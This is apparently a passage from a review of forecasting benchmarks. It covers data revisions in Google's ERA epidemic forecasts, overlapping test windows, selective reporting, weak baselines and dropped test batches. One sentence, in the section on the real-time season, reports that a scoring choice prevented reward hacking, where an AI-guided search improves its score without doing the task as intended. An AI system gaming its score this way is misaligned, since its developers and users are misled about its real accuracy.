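This is strong evidence, although large revisions might be more common in turbulent weeks, when a better model can outperform by a wider margin. But a generally better model should also have won, at least narrowly, where the data hardly changed. Even in those weeks ERA had an advantage, because hub teams that expected revisions had reason to widen their ranges, and the WIS penalises width. Aygün and colleagues observed that ERA's ranges in April 2025 were much narrower than the ensemble's and took this as a sign of precision, but models that never had to allow for revisions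 would also produce narrower ranges. Rerunning the search on the data as they stood each week would show most clearly how much of the gain remains.

The re-analysis also showed that nine of the 1,430 instances accounted for 20% of the total gain. If all instances count equally, ERA gained an average of about 100 WIS points on these nine, compared with 3.2 across all instances. Because the WIS is in units of admissions, one badly forecast week in a large state can outweigh dozens of forecasts for small states. Without the nine, the average gain would still be about 2.6 points.

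Other comparisons in the *Nature* work have the same weakness. ERA re-created eight of the hub's models from their short public descriptions, and six of its versions beat the originals, but the originals had used provisional counts. The abstract also reports that 14 AI-built models outperformed the CDC ensemble, but they did so on only three forecast dates in April 2025, for which the snapshot included perhaps two to four weeks of corrections. On those dates, the model with the season-long advantage did worse than the ensemble, with a WIS of 14.39 against 12.85.

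Aygün and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-analysis. In their paper, they attributed the lower WIS to better prediction rather than "statistical artifacts", but they wrote this before the criticism and were not discussing revisions.

### The real-time season that followed

By then, Google had already begun a stricter test by sending weekly forecasts to CDC's flu challenge, starting in November 2025, and soon also to the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed Google's model among the contributors. Google had to submit each forecast before the outcome was known, so the forecasts could not benefit from later corrections to the data.

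Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, reported that an ensemble of the AI-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC hub ensembles. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards. RSV had no public leaderboard, so the claim for that disease rested on Google's own analyses. In May, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, ranked Google first for average accuracy over the season on all three diseases. The critics of the earlier work acknowledge that the system topped the leaderboards.

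Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the public leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This conflict of interest probably had little effect on the result, since the forecasts were recorded before the outcomes and the score follows a fixed formula.

The two tests differ in more than their data.

| | 2024/25 test | 2025/26 test |
|---|---|---|
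| Diseases | COVID-19 | Flu, COVID-19 and RSV |
| Data behind each forecast | Snapshot of 1 May 2025 | Counts published by the forecast date |
| Google's entry | One selected program at a time | Ensemble of AI-written models |
| Main score | WIS on admissions | WIS on the logarithm of admissions |
| Result against the CDC ensemble | 11% lower WIS | As good or better |

On the logarithmic scale, forecasting 50 admissions when 100 occur is as bad as forecasting 500 when 1,000 occur, so a few large states can no longer dominate the average. Martinson and colleagues also found that optimising on this scale prevented reward hacking, in which the search improves the score without doing the task as intended.

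The real-time season is good evidence that ERA can write forecasting programs that compete with those of expert teams. It does not confirm the 11% figure for 2024/25, because the models, season and scoring were all different. It also does not weaken the re-analysis, which cast doubt on the earlier measurement, not on whether such a system could forecast well.

### Forecasting from data vintages

The remedy is to test on data vintages, which are datasets as they stood on given dates. At each forecast origin, the researcher does the following:

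1. Load the vintage from that date, with its incomplete recent counts.
2. Train the model and choose its settings using only that vintage and earlier ones.
3. Make the forecast and store it.
4. Score it against one later vintage, chosen in advance and used for every model.

The second step is easy to get wrong even without a leak. If a researcher cuts all the training windows from the vintage of the forecast date, nothing leaks, because every value was known by then. But most of those windows end in a count that CDC has already corrected, whereas the input for the real forecast ends in a provisional one, so the model will learn to give the last value too much weight. A better method takes the inputs of each training window from the vintage of that window's own origin, and its targets from the newest vintage available at the forecast date. The model can then learn how unreliable recent counts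 usually are.

The choice of outcome data in the fourth step also affects the score. Kamarthi and colleagues scored leading COVID-19 models against both the first published death counts and the settled ones. The MAE against the first counts was lower by 9.6 on average and by 22.6 in Texas, so evaluators who scored forecasts as soon as those counts came out would have overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be because models trained on provisional counts partly learn to forecast them.

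Vintages are available only if someone saved them at the time. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University keeps dated versions of many US epidemic series, and the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and Philadelphia do the same for economic statistics. For a series without an archive, a researcher can start saving weekly copies now, as Kamarthi and colleagues did, but can't test forecasts for earlier dates using the data available then.

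### Predicting the revisions

Forecasters can also try to predict the corrections. The simplest way is to divide a provisional count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that stage. If first counts have typically been 80% complete, a first count of 80 becomes 100. This works poorly when the share varies from week to week, as it does when a state adds a backlog of late reports.

*Back2Future* is a neural network for the same problem. It adjusts another model's forecasts and needs only that model's past forecasts, not its code. It first links series whose past revisions followed similar patterns, even if they come from different states or measure different things. One network passes information along these links to summarise how each series has been changing, and a second summarises the other model's past forecasts together with the revisions to the death counts. A final part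 combines the two summaries to correct the forecast.

Kamarthi and colleagues studied revision patterns from June to December 2020 and kept January to July 2021 for testing. Their corrections improved leading COVID-19 models, including the official hub ensemble, by 6.65% to 11.24%. These models forecast deaths in a different period, so the gains are not directly comparable with ERA's 11%. Still, they suggest that handling revisions well can improve forecasts by about as much as the whole advantage reported for ERA.

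Large revisions do not always make forecasts worse. Kamarthi and colleagues found that one model, a mechanistic simulation of the epidemic, performed better where the revisions were larger. They suggest that backfill was more complex for COVID-19 than for seasonal flu.

### Revised figures in economics

Macroeconomic forecasters have the same problem over a much longer period. According to the Richmond Fed, annual revisions to US gross domestic product (GDP) can go back several years, and every five years the statisticians also change their methods and data sources. Parts of GDP are estimates from the start, the largest being the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and the information used to make these estimates often arrives late.

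Revised data can make financial returns look more predictable than they were. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) examines whether macroeconomic data predict returns on US Treasury bonds. Revisions accounted for a sizable share of the data's apparent predictive power, including in tests on later data, but investors could not have known the revised figures when they traded.

GDP figures keep changing as the methods behind them change, so economists have no final value to score forecasts against and must choose a vintage of the data. That choice can determine whether a method seems to work. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) tried to correct biased professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP. The bias was clear in past data but changed over time, so it was hard to remove from new forecasts. His corrections reduced the error significantly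 only when the target was the most recent vintage.

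## What a single chronological split leaves untested

A researcher can remove every leak from a chronological split and still learn little about how a model will perform on later data. The split scores one fitted model on one stretch of time, usually starting soon after the training data end.

The ETT records start in July 2016 and the usual split counts 30 days to a month, so the four test months run from late October 2017 to late February 2018 and include no summer. The split leaves the last 3,020 of the 17,420 hours unused. The Weather data cover only 2020, so their test set is the last ten weeks of that year.

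A single split also tests a model soon after training, though the model may stay in use much longer. Suppose the level of a series moves by a random step each month, with variance $s^2$. The ETT test covers the fifth to eighth months after the training data end, when the mean squared change in level averages $6.5s^2$. If the model is still in use a year later without retraining, that average is $18.5s^2$, almost three times as large. Instance normalization would remove most of this change, but not a similar drift in the series' dynamics.

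### Thousands of windows, few separate tests

A test set of $n$ steps contains $n-H+1$ windows of horizon $H$ if the window moves one step at a time, but at most $\lfloor n/H\rfloor$ of them have non-overlapping targets. The ILI test set is the last 20% of 966 weeks, or 193 weeks. *Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) lists 170 test windows for it, which matches a horizon of 24 weeks (193 − 24 + 1 = 170). At the longest horizon, 60 weeks, there are 134 windows, and at most three have non-overlapping targets.

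The same calculation for the other datasets, using the usual splits and each dataset's longest horizon, gives these counts.

| Dataset | Test set | Horizon | Overlapping windows | Windows without shared targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 1,517 days | 720 | 798 | 2 |
| ILI | 193 weeks | 60 | 134 | 3 |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 2,880 hours | 720 | 2,161 | 4 |
| Traffic | 3,508 hours | 720 | 2,789 | 4 |
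| Electricity | 5,260 hours | 720 | 4,541 | 7 |
| Weather | 10,539 ten-minute steps | 720 | 9,820 | 14 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 11,520 quarter-hours | 720 | 10,801 | 16 |

The 16 windows of ETTm cover the same four months as the four windows of ETTh, so the finer sampling adds windows but no new weather or demand.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, uses a common formula for comparing two models on $N$ successive forecasts:

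$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between one forecast's difference in score and the next. With 60 daily forecasts and $r=0.5$, the effective sample size is 20.

This formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each further step, which is not how overlapping windows behave. If the errors at different hours are unrelated, the scores of two windows that start $k$ steps apart have a correlation of about $1-k/H$, the share of targets they have in common, and the effective number of windows becomes

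$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\left(1-\frac kH\right)}=\frac NH.$$

At a 720-hour horizon, the hourly ETT test set has 2,161 overlapping windows, which amount to about three independent ones (2,161/720). The effective number is usually even lower because hourly errors are correlated. For example, a forecast that misses a cold spell is wrong for every hour of it.

Treating overlapping windows as independent can mislead when two models have similar scores. Suppose that in the four non-overlapping windows of ETTh1, model A's MSE differs from model B's by −0.03, +0.01, −0.02 and 0.00. A is better by 0.01 on average, but the standard error of that average is 0.009, so the advantage could easily be chance. A researcher who treated all 2,161 overlapping windows as independent, with the same spread, would calculate a standard error of 0.0004 and wrongly conclude that A was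 clearly better.

Overlapping forecasts don't always have strongly correlated errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used 61 weather forecasts started six days apart and measured each one's error 35 days ahead. Neighbouring forecasts covered mostly the same days, but their errors at that single lead time had a correlation of only 0.08, and the effective sample size was about 52. Long-horizon benchmarks average errors over the whole horizon, so they don't get this low correlation between overlapping forecasts.

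In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) measured the effect of overlapping windows in a related task, recognising people's activities from wearable sensors. When neighbouring windows shared 75% of their data, there were almost four times as many windows as without overlap, but they held only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations with two equally good models, a standard 5% significance test that treated those windows as independent wrongly found a difference 16.9% of the time. Shi and colleagues found no correction factor that would work everywhere. Neighbouring windows in forecasting benchmarks share nearly all their data, so the distortion there is probably larger.

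The simulations also covered the harder question of which model would do better on a person who was not in the data. Treating windows as independent gave false positives 72.4% of the time. Allowing for correlation over time within each recording only lowered this to 66.2%, whereas counting each person once lowered it to 5.5%. Forecasters face the same problem when they ask how a model will do in a new regime, because each regime counts as one observation and a four-month test set may contain only one.

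Adding more series helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. *DBCM* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasters that adjust themselves during the test, examined how errors vary across a dataset's series. On Electricity, 30% of the independent directions in which the 321 clients' errors could vary accounted for 83% of the variation, compared with about 30% if the errors had been unrelated. On Weather, the same share of directions accounted for 98%. The clients still provide many more than one observation, but they all cover the same few months.

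### Cycles that continue into the test period

Saqur and colleagues compared the autocorrelation of the ETT series (their correlation with their own past values) in the training and test periods. In both periods, the main peak was often at or near 24 hours for the hourly data and near 96 steps, also one day, for the 15-minute data. In the Weather data, the strongest peak for temperature was at 141 steps in training and 140 in testing, close to the 144 ten-minute steps in a day. Wind speed had no such regularity, with peaks at 4 and 102 steps.

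A model that continues the recent daily pattern can therefore score well. Saqur and colleagues fitted a plain autoregression, a method from the 1950s, with the number of lags chosen automatically. Across the four ETT datasets and four horizons, its MSE was lower than iTransformer's in all 16 comparisons and lower than TimeMixer++'s in 14. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the autoregression scored 0.357, iTransformer 0.386 and TimeMixer++ 0.361. A few pretrained models did slightly better than the autoregression on some tasks, such as 0.283 against 0.299 on ETTm1.

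Saqur and colleagues took most of the networks' scores from other papers, so differences in lookback and tuning may explain part of the result. Their comparison lists DLinear's score on the same ETTh1 task as 0.375, 0.379 and 0.397, depending on who ran it. Even so, four decimal points of progress over a linear model would be small for several years of work, and the comparison is little evidence that the newer networks have learned anything about how these series change.

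But periodicity alone doesn't explain why simple models win. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, tested more than 45 models under one training procedure and sorted the datasets by their patterns over time. Linear models beat the more complex networks only on datasets without stable patterns. ETT may be both periodic and unstable, with daily cycles that keep their shape while the level drifts. In that case, a flexible network could fit more details of the training year that don't recur, while a linear model would carry the cycle forward.

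### Exchange rates and the last value

The Exchange dataset has no daily or weekly cycle for a model to extrapolate. The blog post *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024) plots the yen–dollar rate beside an artificial random walk, and the two look alike. A random walk is a running sum of random shocks, and its best forecast is its last value. According to the post, economic models that use each country's price levels can sometimes beat that forecast, but the benchmark contains only exchange rates.

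For a random walk, the expected squared error of the last-value forecast grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead, so going from 96 to 720 steps should multiply the average error by 721/97, or about 7.4. In Jeon and colleagues' results, DLinear's error rose from 0.081 to 0.838, a factor of 10.3. That is roughly what a random walk would produce, and the extra error may come from the model or from trends during those years.

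The test set also holds only two separate windows at that horizon. Before any adjustment, five of the six models in Jeon and colleagues' comparison scored between 0.83 and 0.94, and the sixth scored 1.40. With two windows, the order of the first five could depend on which way the currencies happened to move. Readers can't tell whether any of the models has skill on this dataset when a paper omits the last-value forecast, as the blog post says the papers introducing *Autoformer* and iTransformer did.

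### Calm windows and a few large errors

Averaging over all test windows weights them equally, so the ordinary ones dominate the score. Suppose 95% of windows are calm and 5% are disturbed by a storm or a holiday that falls on an unusual day. Model A has an MSE of 0.30 on calm windows and 1.50 on disturbed ones, while model B has 0.34 and 0.80. A ranks first, with an average of 0.360 to B's 0.363, although its error on disturbed windows is almost twice B's. If 20% of windows are disturbed after deployment, A's average error rises to 0.54 and B's only to 0.43.

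A short test set may contain no disturbance. If disturbances arrive at random, once every two years on average, a four-month test period contains none about 85% of the time ($e^{-4/24}\approx0.85$). When it does contain one, that disturbance may dominate the score. ILI is closer to this second case, since its 193 test weeks include about four influenza seasons and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. One unusual winter can affect dozens of overlapping windows.

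Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto recommend publishing the distribution of errors across windows alongside the average. They suggest a Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted errors with those expected from a reference distribution, so that irregular windows stand out. They also caution that a large error in such a window may reflect an unpredictable event more than a weak model. Comparing several models on the same irregular windows would help distinguish between these causes.

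Averaging the error over the horizon also hides differences between forecasts. A forecast that is moderately accurate for all 720 steps may have the same MSE as one that is excellent for the first 100 steps and useless afterwards. A planner who needs the last week of the month would want only the moderately accurate one.

Progress in forecasting may be uneven across types of series. *It's TIME* (2026), the paper behind the TIME benchmark, compared results on series with and without particular features. The leading pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, showed larger gains on stable series than on unstable ones. An average taken mostly over stable series would therefore overstate how much newer models have improved on unstable series.

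### How much shift the standard tests contain

Jeon and colleagues justify an additional test with artificial shifts by writing that standard benchmarks "often exhibit only mild distribution shifts" in their original test splits. They give no measurement to support this judgement, and a harder test suits them because their method is designed for shifting data.

Their main results offer some indirect support for it. They gave trained forecasters small correction modules that learn from the test data as it arrives, which reduced MSE by an average of 6.2% over 144 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. Part of that gain comes from newer data, since the method revises the later steps of a forecast once the first steps are known. The average reduction was 8.9% at 720 steps, and the largest gains were on Exchange, where PatchTST's error fell by 25%. If shift were greatly increasing these models'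 errors on most datasets, the modules should probably have reduced them more, although a small module can't correct for every kind of change.

Other descriptions of the shift vary by dataset. *TimeRFT* (2026) finds differences between training and test distributions within the same dataset but calls them moderate. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) describes near-periodic series as only moderately shifted and leaves Traffic, Electricity and Weather out of its tests. *APT* (2025) also rates those three as stable but attributes "severe distribution shift" to ETT and Exchange. *SteerCast* (2026) treats Exchange as a stress test for models that rely on recurring patterns.

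These judgements conflict partly because they rest on different measurements. The distance between training and test values can be large when only the level has moved, a change that instance normalization mostly removes, as *Severe but Harmless* (2026) notes. ETT can thus show a severe shift in level while its daily cycle stays the same. *TIFO* (2026), by contrast, compared the strength of fast and slow fluctuations in the training and test parts of Electricity and found that instance normalization barely reduced the difference. No one seems to have measured the shift in all nine datasets on one scale, as the forecast error it causes.

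The standard split also leaves untested a larger difference within ETT, between its two stations. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared the stations' hourly data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The average over the seven variables was 0.751. Researchers normally train and test on the same station, so their scores don't measure how well a model trained on one station forecasts the other. Much of this gap may again come from differences in level and scale.

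### The case for stable series and fixed splits

Many users forecast stable, periodic series. A grid operator, for example, needs a demand forecast every day, and most days resemble the same weekday a week earlier. A low average error on periodic data is useful for that purpose, and the autoregression's results suggest that a model that needs little computation may be enough. The problem is presenting the same score as evidence of robustness, as some papers do.

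Even for ordinary days, the benchmark may not match the user's task. *Time series benchmarks are broken* gives the example of electricity prices, which are not among the nine standard datasets but appear in many recent papers. European traders bid around noon for the whole next day, so they need one forecast a day that starts 12 hours ahead. In the usual test, the model instead makes a new forecast every hour, starting with the next hour.

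A stronger defence of fixed splits is that they let readers compare papers. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, who criticise the current system, agree that standard rules have improved comparability. Shao and colleagues show how badly comparisons can fail without such rules. Papers testing Graph WaveNet, a traffic model, on the same data with the same inputs and horizon reported mean absolute errors from 19.36 to 28.15. Shao and colleagues' own run scored 18.80. The task was the same, so the differences came from training settings, data processing and the code that computed the score.

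Researchers could agree on a shared protocol with several cut dates for each series, as in repeated holdout, and publish the score for each date. Every paper would still use the same data, and readers could see whether a model's advantage held in more than one period. This takes more computation, and it doesn't help much with a dataset as short as ILI, where earlier cuts leave little data for training.

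## Repeated tuning and selective reporting

Fixed splits let readers compare papers, but they also lead researchers to try one model after another on the same few test months. Researchers then report the lowest error they found in each paper, and the lowest of many errors is partly due to luck. This luck is the main part of the selection term in the gap between a published score and the error in use, and it arises even when everyone is honest.

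### The luck in a winning score

Suppose 20 groups each build a forecasting model, and all 20 models are equally good, with a long-run MSE of 0.400. On one particular test set, each score differs from 0.400 by chance, typically by 1%, or 0.004. The average of the 20 scores will be close to 0.400, but readers look at the lowest one. If the chance differences are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best of $n$ models, in units of the typical difference, is

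$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Equally good models | How much better the winner looks than it is | Winner's expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.394 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.393 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.390 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.387 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models but in direct proportion to the noise. For a benchmark whose longest horizon has only three or four separate test windows, a noise estimate of 1% is probably too low. Many papers train each network several times from different random seeds, but this does not measure the noise because every run is tested on the same months.

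Models tested on the same windows share much of the random variation in their scores, since a calm test period lowers every score. Only the variation they do not share can affect which model wins. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the figures in the middle column are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 models therefore looks 0.9% better than it is, instead of 1.9%.

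A researcher can avoid the bias by comparing variants on the validation set and opening the test set once. In practice, people look at the test score, change something and look again. Even a group that never does this starts from published designs that other groups kept because they scored well on the same test months. Small gains can then accumulate. Suppose each change has no real effect on accuracy but typically moves the test score up or down by 0.1%. If researchers keep a change whenever the score improves, the average gain per attempt is 0.04%, and 100 attempts in a row produce an apparent improvement of 4%. Testing the same 100 changes separately against the original model and keeping only the best would produce 0.25%.

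*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares such searches to a newsletter scam. The swindler tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received nothing but correct predictions after ten weeks. Readers of forecasting papers are in a similar position because they rarely hear about the variants that failed. This also makes it impossible to calculate how much of the progress on the standard datasets is luck.

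### Choosing the datasets

Roque and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how easily a researcher could make a particular method look best by choosing which datasets to report. They tested 13 methods on 13 datasets, then compared the rankings on smaller selections. By picking the right four datasets from the 715 possible combinations, a researcher could present any of six methods (46%) as the best and any of ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, any of seven methods (54%) could come first.

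Depending on the datasets chosen, Informer and a temporal convolutional network could rank anywhere from first to last, whereas exponential smoothing ranked more consistently. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. These figures show how much room there is for cherry-picking, but they do not measure how often it happens. A researcher who picks three datasets in good faith can also end up with a misleading set.

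A paper's datasets can give less protection than their number suggests. *TimeCF* (2025), for example, uses six, but four of them are versions of ETT, which comes from only two stations. Averaging can also change how strong the results look. The iTransformer paper claimed the lowest MSE in 33% of its individual comparisons, but in 71% after averaging over the horizons and merging the four ETT datasets into one.

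### How small changes of set-up reorder the models

In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks while searching for good settings. They found that slight changes to the experiment could overturn the claim that new models advance the state of the art.

The first version of the study, *Position* (2025), tested the changes on five models. It gave each model the same 40-trial search, with lookback windows from 96 to 512 steps, and chose settings by validation error. The table shows the average test MSE of four of the models. The fifth, TimeMixer, failed to converge in at least one run on Exchange, which raised its average error on that dataset above 33,000.

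| What the average covers | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | **0.57** |
| Without MotorImagery | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | **0.48** |
| Six datasets, without the 96-step horizon | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| Six datasets, without 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| Six datasets, without 336 steps | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
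| Six datasets, without 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Nearly all of iTransformer's large lead came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which its error was less than half that of its rivals. On the six more familiar datasets, the winner depended on which horizon the average left out. DLinear's win is odd because its error, calculated from the four averages, was about 0.68 at 336 steps but only 0.47 at 720. Forecasting further ahead should be harder, so the 336-step result probably came from a bad training run, and leaving out that horizon hid it.

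Ranks are less sensitive to such outliers. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, and the averages over the 14 datasets ran from 2.93 to 3.21. In their original papers, PatchTST had won 87.5% of its comparisons, TimeXer 85.7% and TimeMixer 93.8%. These claims do not strictly contradict one another, since each paper compared its model mostly with older ones, but it is hard to see how successive models could each beat older ones so often and still perform about equally.

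Brigato and colleagues then built their own model, iPatch, by combining parts of iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models, which many papers would report as a new state of the art. But a Friedman test, which checks whether models' ranks differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95. With 14 datasets the test would miss small real differences, so this doesn't prove the models are equal.

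They concluded that iPatch beats iTransformer because it won on 11 of the 14 datasets, with a p-value of 0.05. This evidence is weaker than it looks. An exact two-sided test gives 0.057, and the six models form 15 pairs, so chance alone would produce about one result near 5%. However, iPatch was designed as an improved iTransformer, so that pair was the natural one to test.

### A lookback window fixed at 96 steps

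Many papers give every model 96 past steps as input, and *TimeCF* explains this as a way to ensure fair competition. Those 96 steps span four days of hourly data but only 16 hours of the ten-minute Weather data, which is less than one daily cycle. Traffic's weekly cycle of 168 hours does not fit in the window.

The choice of input length can matter more than the choice of model. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, averaged the released results of CycleNet, a small model built around recurring cycles. On Traffic, its MSE was 0.486 with 96 steps of input and 0.406 with 720, a reduction of 16%. On ETTh1, the same model did best with 336 steps, so a longer input isn't always better.

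A fixed input window also favours some kinds of model over others. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, found that models which treat each series separately tend to need long windows, while models which process all series together often do well with short ones. Changing the window could also reverse the order of two models that process all series together. On Weather, Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with 96 steps of input but lost to it with 336. When they tuned the window for each model and dataset, the version of PatchTST that treats series separately had the best average rank on the seven standard datasets they used, ahead of newer models whose papers had reported beating it.

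Some papers tune the lookback window only for their own model. IRPA, one of the examples in the same study, tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for its own model but left every baseline at 96. Users can choose the window, so giving every model an equal tuning budget comes closer to what the comparison should measure, although a fixed window saves computing time and gives each model the same information.

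### Baselines that nobody tuned

Researchers spend more effort on their own model than on the models they compare it with. Brigato and colleagues lowered DLinear's MSE on the Weather dataset at a 96-step horizon by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, by tuning its settings. DLinear's original paper had already reported 0.176, but several later papers reported 0.196, the result with a short fixed input window.

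In 2025, *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* also argued that weak baselines can exaggerate the progress of forecasting models, including pretrained ones. Studies that use GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with a public leaderboard for pretrained forecasters, usually include only simple baselines such as the seasonal naive forecast or DLinear. Ordinary linear regression, when carefully tuned, outperformed iTransformer and even Chronos Base, a popular pretrained model.

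Comparisons often leave out classical methods. The papers that introduced PatchTST, Crossformer and FEDformer did not test against linear regression or vector autoregression, which forecasts several series jointly from their past values. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of forecasting methods, included both. On NASDAQ stock data, vector autoregression had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.522 for the best of four recent neural and linear models. Linear regression narrowly led on wind power data. But neither method is a safe choice for every dataset, because on ILI linear regression had an error of 4.856, compared with 0.835 for PatchTST.

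### Scores copied from earlier papers

Retraining ten baselines takes a lot of compute, so many papers take their scores from an earlier one. *TimeMachine* (2024), for instance, used the baseline results from the iTransformer paper. It also adopted the evaluation code of iTransformer and PatchTST, which makes reusing the scores easier to defend. But if the earlier paper didn't tune its baselines, the copied scores understate how well those baselines can perform, and nobody is likely to notice.

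Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, advise against combining new results with published ones unless the evaluation set-up is identical. This advice is hard to follow. Abdelmalak and colleagues, whose paper is about fair tuning, ran out of memory in some experiments on Electricity and Traffic and filled the gaps with scores from the TimeMixer paper, which they marked with an asterisk.

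Even a model's reported parameter count, which anyone can compute from its code, varies between papers. Ait Yahia and colleagues found reports of 462 and 133,600 parameters for the same small model, FITS, on the Electricity dataset. Different forecast horizons account for less than a factor of two of that difference.

### Test windows that disappear

Programs test a network on batches of windows. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and code that many projects inherited from *Informer* discards it. The test set then depends on the batch size, which should affect only speed.

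Qiu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ETTh2, whose 2,880 test hours yield 2,545 windows at a horizon of 336 steps. The table shows the MSE of three models and the number of windows lost when the last batch is dropped.

| Batch size | Windows lost | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | **0.412** |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | **0.408** |
| 64 | 49 | **0.400** | 0.473 | 0.402 |
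| 128 | 113 | **0.375** | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 241 | **0.356** | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.348** | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer, an older Transformer, performs best of the three on the full test set. With batches of 64 or more, PatchTST performs best, and its error falls by up to 17% even though its forecasts don't change.

The dropped windows are the last 113 in the test period, and on this dataset they are also the hardest. Their error can be calculated from the table if only the batch size changed between rows. On that assumption, PatchTST's MSE was about 1.40 on these windows and 0.375 on the rest, while FEDformer's was about 0.84 and 0.392, a much smaller increase. Because the windows overlap, they cover a single episode of about 19 days, which is too little to show that FEDformer is generally more robust.

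Dropping the last test batch affects small datasets most, since a large test set loses only a tiny share of its windows. The error is well known, and most of the repositories that Ait Yahia and colleagues checked in September 2026 had fixed it. Five still dropped the last batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. The xPatch developers say they do this to match published baselines, and they point to separate results on the full test set. Comparing new models with scores copied from earlier papers can therefore keep the error in use.

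### Changing several design choices at once

A new model usually differs from its rivals in more than the component named in the paper's title. In a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Moretti and colleagues distinguish four design choices: whether the model shares all its parameters between series or keeps some for each series, whether it receives extra inputs such as the hour and the weekday, how it processes the past of each series, and whether it includes a mechanism for relating the series to one another.

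Experiments by Moretti and colleagues show that the choice to include parameters for each series can reverse a ranking. TimeMixer has some of these parameters, in a normalisation step that a reader would find only in the code, while iTransformer, as published, has none. The researchers removed these parameters from TimeMixer, added similar ones to iTransformer, and measured the MSE on Electricity at 96 steps.

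| Set-up | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| As published | **0.151** | 0.154 |
| Both with parameters for each series | 0.151 | **0.139** |
| Both without them | 0.180 | **0.154** |

TimeMixer wins only when the two models differ in whether they use separate parameters for each series. The same reversal occurs on Weather. On Traffic, though, separate parameters made iTransformer and two other Transformers worse, so no single choice is right for every dataset.

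iTransformer originally received calendar inputs that PatchTST and DLinear did not. Adding them lowered PatchTST's error on Traffic from 0.383 to 0.355 and DLinear's error on a solar power dataset from 0.285 to 0.246. By contrast, iTransformer's defining component, attention between series, contributed little. When Moretti and colleagues replaced it with a simple feedforward layer, the model's error changed by at most 1% on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on the solar data.

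Moretti and colleagues recommend changing one component at a time and publishing a short standard description of each model's design choices. The main objection is that comparisons of whole systems have worked well elsewhere, as in the M competitions, a long-running series of forecasting contests. They accept that this has merit. Someone who only wants to pick a model doesn't need to know which component produced the gain, if the comparison gave every model the same inputs. But without knowing, someone designing the next model may copy a part that did nothing.

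### Testing the best of many models

White's reality check accounts for the possibility that the best of many models won by luck. Its null hypothesis is that even the best of all the models tried is no better than the reference, whereas an ordinary significance test compares only one model with the reference.

1. For each test period $t$ and each model $k$, subtract the model's error from the reference's error, which gives $f_{k,t}$.
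2. Average these differences over the $n$ periods to get $\bar f_k$, and record the largest, $V=\max_k\sqrt n\,\bar f_k$.
3. Build an artificial test record by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive periods. Use the same periods for every model, so that the record keeps the correlations over time and between models.
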